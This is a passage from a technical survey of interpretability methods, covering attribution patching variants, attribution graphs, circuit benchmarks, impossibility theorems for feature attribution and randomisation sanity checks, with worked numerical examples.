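EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues, scores edges, the connections between components, because a component may matter to one later component and not to another. It replaces the single gradient with the average gradient over several runs, each on a different blend of the two inputs' token embeddings, and multiplies this average by the total difference in activation. Five blends are enough in practice.

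They evaluate the scores by building circuits, which are small subsets of edges meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They keep the edges in the circuit and replace all others with their activations from the second run. A circuit's faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the model's performance with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's performance on the first input and b′ is its performance on the second. A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the full model's performance.

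On six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from ordinary attribution patching. For subject–verb agreement, ordinary attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP (the feed-forward block that follows attention in each layer). In the indirect object identification task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should predict "Mary". On this task, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, whereas circuits based on actual patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

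EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the patching effects, but its errors in estimating them were not consistently smaller. This is probably because patching, like occlusion, changes one activation at a time, while blending the inputs changes all of them together, and using more blends would not remove this difference.

EAP-IG also departs from a true path integral, because activations need not change at a constant rate as the inputs blend. Let a = x², let the score be ReLU(2a − 1), and let x rise from 0 to 1. The score's slope with respect to a is 0 until x ≈ 0.71 and 2 after that, so its average over x is about 0.59. Multiplying this average by the total change in a gives 0.59, but the score actually rises by 1. The correct calculation, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in a over that step, then sums the results. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya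 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two versions seem to agree closely for language models in practice.

### Relevance coefficients in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but replace the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their rules hold normalisation divisors and attention weights constant and split a gate's relevance equally. They compared the results with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, using eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

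The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. RelP holds attention weights constant, so it gives no attribution to queries and keys, the components for which Kramár and colleagues designed their attention correction. It also doesn't help when a ReLU switches on or off between the two runs. For ReLU(2a − 1), the relevance coefficient at a = 1 is 2, the same as the gradient, so RelP also gives 2 instead of 1. The high correlations suggest that normalisation and smooth activation functions cause much of the error in MLP outputs, but they come from one narrow task with three sentence templates.

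### Attribution graphs

One can replace parts of a nonlinear network so that the effects to be measured become linear, instead of improving the estimate for the original network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of new units that imitate the MLPs. Each unit reads a token's vector at one layer, is active only above a threshold, and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises errors in the MLP outputs and the number of active units. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active per token. Many units respond to a recognisable concept, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

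For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their actual values. They also add a constant error term wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP's output exactly. The value entering each unit t, before its threshold, is now a sum over earlier nodes s:

h_t = Σ_s a_s · w_{s→t}.

The nodes of the attribution graph are active transcoder units, token embeddings and error terms. The weight w_{s→t} sums all the linear paths from s to t, and the product a_s·w_{s→t} is the strength of the edge from s to t.

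Since h_t is linear in the earlier activations, gradient × input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give the same direct effect, a_s·w_{s→t}, and the edges into a unit add up to its input. The graph also shows intermediate steps. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through units that promote the word's first letter. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the weaker nodes, which typically reduces the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

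However, the linear edges describe the replacement and may not describe the original. The error terms make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, just as Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces an output by construction. Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. On some prompts, the error terms dominate. For an obfuscated request to write malware, for example, almost all nodes on the obfuscated words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

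Like the detached Jacobian, the graph holds attention weights fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but omits the step that makes the prediction possible, in which attention finds the word that followed the previous "Aunt". The graph also omits units that are inactive because others suppress them, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, the model may answer a question because a familiar name switched off a unit for declining to answer.

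The transcoder can also reproduce the right values through different steps from those the original network uses. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt about Copenhagen. A transcoder with separate units for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, while the cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into units in the first layer. This makes the graph simpler, but if the original network does build up its representation step by step, the graph misrepresents that process.

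They therefore tested whether changing an activation in the original network had the effects the replacement predicted. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. When they switched off individual units, the influence scores from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on other units. This agreement is good enough to suggest which mechanisms to test, but the tests are still needed. The figures date from March 2025 and describe the transcoders of that time.

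### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparing methods by their own tests makes it hard to tell which one finds the components a model relies on. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and others published in 2025, provides common tasks and a common measure. Its circuit-localisation track has 12 combinations of task and model:

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
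| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Addition and subtraction (two tasks) | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Science questions, easy set | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Science questions, hard set | Llama 3.1 8B |

A method ranks the components, and the benchmark keeps the top k and patches the rest with activations from a second input. The score is the difference between the pre-softmax outputs for the correct answers to the two inputs. Faithfulness is this score, rescaled to be 0 when every component is patched and 1 for the intact model. The main measure, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the proportion of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

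If a method's circuits matched the model at every size, its CPR would be about 1. CPR can be higher because some components lower the score for the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger score difference than the whole model. A high CPR therefore means that the method finds the components that promote the answer, not that its circuits behave like the model. The measure also gives half its weight to circuits with more than half the components. Arora and colleagues note that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from these larger circuits, because faithfulness reaches 1 when the circuit includes everything.

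### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues' method, from September 2026, learns the ranking directly. It gives each of N components H a score s_H, initially zero. At each training step it draws a pair of inputs and a random budget k, and computes a weight for each component:

α_H = σ(s_H + c_k),

where σ is the sigmoid function and c_k is the number that makes the weights sum to k. Each component then outputs α_H times the value it computes plus (1 − α_H) times its value from the second run. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to make the correct answer more likely. As the budget grows, every weight rises, so the components kept for a small budget remain in the larger ones, like nested Matryoshka dolls.

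The method ranked first for circuits made of edges on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that these circuits produce a much larger score difference than the full model. The method is trained to maximise this difference.

Arora and colleagues also propose a measure that does not reward such excess. It counts how often the circuit still favors the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight. By this measure, their method was better than Integrated Gradients for some types of component and slightly behind it for others. Its advantage over older methods is therefore much less clear when the goal is to find a small circuit that preserves the model's answers.

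The first training step amounts to attribution patching at a partly patched run. Let A_H be the derivative of the benchmark score with respect to α_H. By the chain rule, A_H is the gradient of the score with respect to the component's output, times the difference between the value the component computes and its value from the second run. This has the form gradient × (input − baseline).

The budget is fixed, so raising one score lowers c_k and with it all the other weights. At the start all scores are zero and every weight equals t = k/N. The sigmoid's slope is then t(1 − t), and the derivative of the benchmark score with respect to s_H is

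t(1 − t) · (A_H − average of A over all components).

The first step is therefore centred gradient × input, with each component's value measured relative to the average. When the budget is random, the expected step averages this expression over t from 0 to 1. The result is proportional to a centred version of Integrated Gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path, apart from a small error that shrinks as N grows.

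The proof assumes plain gradient descent. For the edge circuits, Arora and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with its usual settings, which make the first step depend mainly on the sign of the centred value. A component's score therefore reflects how often it is above average along the path, rather than how far above average it is.

For the example unit's two components, the only possible budget is 1, so both weights start at 1/2. The unit is on, A is (2, 1), and the average is 1.5. The derivatives are 1/4 · 0.5 = 1/8 for x1 and −1/8 for x2. Their sum is zero, not the score difference of 2. Further training raises the first score and lowers the second without limit, because more weight on x1 always increases the output. Only the ranking is meaningful, so the impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions does not apply. Training also uses many pairs of inputs, so the ranking describes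 a task rather than a single prediction.

### The choice of components

All of these methods start from a list of components, and changing the list can change the answer even when the network and both runs stay the same. For instance, we can also describe the example unit's two activations by p = (x1 + x2)/2 and q = (x1 − x2)/2. The unit then computes ReLU(3p + q − 1), with p = 1 and q = 0 in the first run and p = q = 0 in the second. Patching p lowers the score by 2 and patching q does nothing, so only one of these components matters, whereas x1 and x2 both matter in the original description. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no basis in the unit's function for preferring either one.

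Learned directions can make circuits much smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model using sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, learn units that are rarely active. About 100 of these units accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, the autoencoders do not reproduce the activations exactly. Removing the part they missed in the tokens' main vectors severely damaged performance, so the learned units do not fully account for the computation.

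Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work better for single neurons or heads than for whole layers, because a smaller change is more likely to stay in the range where the network is nearly linear. Patching a large component can also hide opposing effects within it. If one neuron in an MLP raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, patching the whole MLP may show no effect. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the learned rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly on MLP blocks, not attention heads.

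Two circuits can share many components and still work differently. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the one for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The overlap between their components was 0.58, where 1 means identical sets. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, perhaps partly because the category circuit is much larger.

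Using learned units does not determine the right level of detail either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a transcoder unit that was active on all of them. They found none, and the units became more specialised as the transcoder grew. They group related units by hand to make the graphs readable, so the number of components that appear to produce a word depends partly on the transcoder's size and partly on how the person reading the graph groups the units.

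## What can be concluded about a network from its attributions

People usually compute attributions to answer a further question. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the model's score, a task researchers call recourse. A hospital may want to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark, a spurious feature. Both questions concern the network's behaviour at inputs near x. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large group of methods, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, such questions cannot be answered reliably from the attributions alone.

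### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a user must choose between two descriptions of how the score depends on feature j within a distance δ of its current value, for example that the score rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and applies a rule, possibly randomized, to them. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that it accepts that description. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second description.

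A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2. One who always chooses the second description has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. All such guessing gives specificity = 1 − sensitivity. By the theorem, no rule based on the attributions does better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem has three premises:

- The method satisfies completeness. Also, if the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get for its own term alone. Bilodeau and colleagues call the second condition linearity, but in the terms used so far it follows from completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together.
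- The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood. A single baseline must differ from x by more than δ in feature j. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly.

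Occlusion and the trained scores of Matryoshka Attribution are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they may still give wrong answers.

The proof changes the function away from x until the attribution has any desired value. With one feature, an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 1/4, two functions are enough to show this:

f_up(z) = 1 − z/3 + (4/3)·ReLU(z − 3/4),

f_down(z) = 1 + z/3 − (4/3)·ReLU(z − 3/4).

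The table adds a third function, f(z) = z, for comparison.

| Function | z = 0 | z = 3/4 | z = 1 | z = 5/4 | Attribution at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_up | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 0 |
| f_down | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| f(z) = z | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

The function f_up falls until z = 3/4 and then rises, while f_down does the opposite. Both functions equal 1 at the input and at the baseline, so every complete method gives them an attribution of 0. If a rule returns "falling" with probability q for an attribution of 0, it is correct for f_down with probability q and for f_up with probability 1 − q. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, which proves the inequality. The third function is identical to f_up throughout the neighbourhood but has a different attribution.

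Tilting the outer line until the score at the baseline is f(x) − φ produces another attribution φ. For a distribution of baselines, the average score over them must equal f(x) − φ. With several features, the function can be a sum in which only feature j's term is nonzero.

The same construction works for the example unit. The function

(10/3)·x1 − 4·ReLU(x1 − 1/2) + (2/3)·x2

has the same scores as the unit at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the same Integrated Gradients attributions, 4/3 and 2/3. But raising x1 from (1, 1) lowers this function at a rate of 2/3, whereas it raises the example unit at a rate of 2. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the score. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which guarantees a bad fit only in some neighbourhood, this result applies to the neighbourhood that the user asks about.

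An attribution of zero also does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not strictly cover a criterion that a trial either applies or drops, because it assumes features that vary continuously or at least take more than a few values. But the inference is still unsafe, since interactions that cancel can also produce a Shapley value of zero.

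### What the gradient can answer

The gradient, which is not a complete method, distinguishes f_up from f_down because their slopes at z = 1 are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can also distinguish sensitive features from insensitive ones if δ is small enough. A feature is insensitive if changing it by up to δ can change the score by at most δε/2, and sensitive if it can change the score by more than δε, where ε is a chosen level of sensitivity.

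They state this for whole classes of differentiable functions, but their proof chooses δ after fixing the function. No single δ works for all differentiable functions, because a function with a narrow bump near x can still have zero gradient at x, as a constant function does. A limit on the curvature makes a single δ possible. If the second derivative is at most M, the earlier bound of ½·M·t² on the gradient's error implies that, for δ up to ε/(2M), the derivative is at most 3ε/4 in the insensitive case and above 3ε/4 in the sensitive one.

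Complete methods still fail under the same curvature limit if the baseline is more than about 3ε/M from x, because the score can smoothly reverse direction over that distance. A ReLU network needs no curvature limit as long as the change in input stays inside the linear region, where the gradient gives the exact change in score.

### Average models and trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore study a family of functions too simple for the theorem to apply, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, at x = 1, the sign of a complete attribution differs from the sign of the slope with probability between 25% and 50% if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between 1/2 and 1.

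The proof also needs the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the attribution is 0.36·a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. But with a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the attribution is 0.36·a − 0.2 and the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The high error rate therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

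They also tested networks trained on eight datasets. Five were tabular, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age. The other three were image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network.

To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moving one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, they asked whether raising the feature gave a higher average score than lowering it. For spurious features, they asked whether the score varied more across the copies than in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds.

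Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, though both were often near chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks but not others. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so that local slopes predicted more of their behaviour.

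The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than the tabular ones. They concern single pixels, which usually have little effect on an image classifier. The software also computed Shapley values for images by blocking out groups of pixels. LIME fitted its linear model to only 100 noisy copies, although even the digit images have 784 pixels. When a linear model has more coefficients than data points, the penalty on the coefficients mostly determines their values. These objections do not apply to the plain gradient, which is exact and also failed.

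### Objections to the theorem

One objection is that training produces particular kinds of networks, which may never compute the functions constructed to mislead a test. The experiments partly answer this, because they used networks trained in the ordinary way, but those networks were small by current standards. Similar tests on larger networks are needed to show how far the result extends.

Studies of retraining suggest that networks can perform well with quite different attributions. *Signal or noise?* compared accurate networks that classify electrocardiograms and were trained with different random seeds. Their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52, and 0.57 even for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. The study relates this to implementation invariance, but that property concerns networks that compute the same function, and equally accurate networks can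 compute different ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds large differences in attributions between decision trees, linear models and neural networks even when their predictions agree. When features are correlated, the collinearity theorem of Caraker and colleagues gives reason to expect their ranking to change between training runs.

The proof is strong because the misleading functions can be very simple, even though the class of models must be rich. f_up and f_down contain one ReLU each. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) overlooks this when it calls the theorem unsurprising on the grounds that it amounts to saying that linear models cannot capture very complex functions. The paper proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups of features as a solution.

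A more serious objection is that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were not designed to measure the effects of small changes. They divide the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score among the features. This difference is zero for both f_up and f_down, so an attribution of 0 is correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This defends the methods but not their common uses, since the theorem shows that an attribution can describe contributions correctly without providing the information needed for recourse.

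A similar mistake is to read attributions as facts about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which are features that have no statistical association with the target but that a model uses to remove noise from other features. Suppose x1 is the target plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the target exactly. With a zero baseline, the attribution to x2 is −x2, which is correct because the model uses x2, even though x2 by itself carries no information about the target.

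*Feature salience* (2026) questions the common assumption that strongly attributed features are informative for the task. In a well-known case it discusses, an LRP map for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. Researchers separately established that the watermark was specific to one class. Both findings were needed to support the conclusion that the network had learned a shortcut.

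### When an explanation is informative

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can settle a particular question. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation allows any firm conclusion about predictions beyond those the score f(x) already allows. They first represent what the user knows about the model as a class of functions. Learning the score at x rules out any functions in the class with a different score there, and learning the explanation also rules out any with a different explanation.

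An explanation narrows the possible functions to those that agree with it. It is informative if, for some number of random inputs, there is a positive probability that the remaining functions cannot produce every combination of predictions on those inputs that was possible before.

If the user knows that the model is affine, for instance, the gradient and the score determine the model completely, so the gradient is informative. An "explanation" that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful but uninformative. The results for common methods depend on the class:

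| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; all polynomials | Functions with bounded slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Interventional Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
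| Anchor: a rule that gives a range for some features, within which a stated share of inputs have the same label as x | Decision trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | Trees of limited depth; trees of any depth, if the share is 100% |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different label | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the counterfactual's score is also given |
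| Closest counterfactual | None of these classes | Trees of any depth; continuous and differentiable functions |

For gradients, the proof changes a function only in a tiny ball around x that contains none of the sampled inputs. The changed function can have any slope at x while its predictions on the sample stay the same. This is why the gradient's guarantee needs a limit on curvature, which prevents the slope from changing too quickly.

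The argument for Shapley values is less obvious, since they depend on the function far from x. With the interventional value function, they depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a random input almost never has exactly the same value as x for any of them. A deep tree with very small leaves can therefore fit any sample and still have the required Shapley values at x.

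An attribution can correctly give a feature's contribution at x without implying anything certain about the predictions for other inputs. This holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where each Shapley value is exactly the feature's own term minus that term's average.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold when explanations are collected for any finite number of inputs, provided that anchors, if used, do not overlap. Each explanation constrains the function only on a part of the input space that can be made arbitrarily small, and a rich enough class contains a function that satisfies all the constraints at once.

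A guarantee about the function makes it possible to draw conclusions about other points. For the example unit at (1, 1), the score of 2 and the gradient (2, 1) do not determine the score at any other point. If we also know that the nearest boundary of the linear region is 0.89 away, we can calculate the score at every point within that distance. A perfect anchor and a closest counterfactual are also informative because each guarantees the label throughout a region. Practical algorithms for counterfactuals usually find a nearby input without proving that it is the closest, so they do not provide this guarantee.

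Averaging can also help. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative for functions that stay within ε of a linear function. Small ripples in the function cause this, but they change a SmoothGrad value by at most about 0.80·ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. SmoothGrad therefore recovers the underlying slope well if σ is much larger than ε.

The definition of informativeness counts only conclusions that are certain, so a gradient is uninformative even to someone who has good reason to think that sharp ripples are rare. But an explanation is informative if it rules out even a few predictions in a tiny neighbourhood, so Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They limit their results to tabular data and leave language models to future work.

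### Randomisation tests

Testing how well an attribution describes a network is hard when nobody knows the correct attribution, and Deng and colleagues note that no measure of this is widely accepted as objective. A much weaker requirement is that the attribution depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this requirement.

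"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of attribution methods. The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The data test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with the first network's. A method that gives similar maps for both networks cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

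The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, which fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that it partly reproduces the image. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces maps that look much like those of some attribution methods. Their analysis of a small convolutional network suggests that this happens because the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on, and this pattern is constant in uniform areas but changes at edges.

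After randomisation, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still looked like the original image, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still resemble the image because of the multiplication by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, every black pixel has the value 0, so gradient × input is zero there whatever the network has learned.

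If a method fails such a test, that is a good reason not to use it for debugging a network. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights or the labels, not that the dependence is correct. For instance, doubling one feature's gradient would give a map that still passes but is wrong.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the tests are also unsuitable for ranking methods. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

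(2·σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Random maps therefore get nearly the best possible score, and noisy gradient maps have an advantage over smoother ones.

A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the output of the lower layers does not depend on a pixel, neither does the score, whatever the weights above, so the pixel's attribution should be zero both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the probability that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total is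 at most about 3%. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones because skip connections carried information past the layer.

In their own comparison, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients in the randomisation test, but were better at finding patches that lowered the score when blurred. However, a map that highlights the main object will do well in a blurring test even if it is the same for every class.

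The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on these tasks, because their maps highlight the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. The paper accepts that an explanation must depend on the model, but concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one of the two methods over the other.

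### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the network at inputs that answer it. To find out whether a higher income would help a loan applicant, one can raise the income in the input and see how the score changes. This shows how the model responds when only income changes, but not whether earning more would also change the applicant's other features.

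A finite number of evaluations can settle a question about a whole range of inputs only if the score cannot change too fast between them. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the score changes by at most L times the largest change in any feature. In their example, with L = 1, the task is to determine whether raising ten pixels under a watermark by up to δ = 0.05 can raise the score by at least ε = 0.01 or never raises it at all. Their method is to evaluate random inputs in this range and report an effect if any of them scores higher than the original.

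This test never gives a false positive, because a single higher score proves that there is an effect. If the score rises by 0.01 at some input, it must also be above its original value at every input whose pixels all differ from that one by less than 0.01. For each pixel, this is an interval of width 0.02 out of a range of 0.05. A random input therefore reveals the effect with probability 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations will detect it more than 90% of the time.

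This estimate does not cover effects at the edge of the range. If the score rises only when all ten pixels have increased by the full 0.05, half of each interval lies outside the range. A random evaluation then finds the effect with probability 0.2^10, and the same reliability requires about 22 million random evaluations. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel finds any such effect with certainty in 3^10 = 59,049 evaluations, because every input in the range is within 0.0084 of a grid point in every pixel. The lower bound that Bilodeau and colleagues prove implies that no method can reach 90% reliability without false alarms in fewer than about 900 evaluations.

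The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so twenty pixels would need about 3.5 billion grid points. The number also depends on L, which someone must establish for the network. If L were 10 instead of 1, the grid would need 26 values per pixel, or about 10^14 evaluations for ten pixels. Checking each of the ten pixels separately with L = 1 takes only 30 evaluations, but it misses effects that appear only when several pixels change at once.
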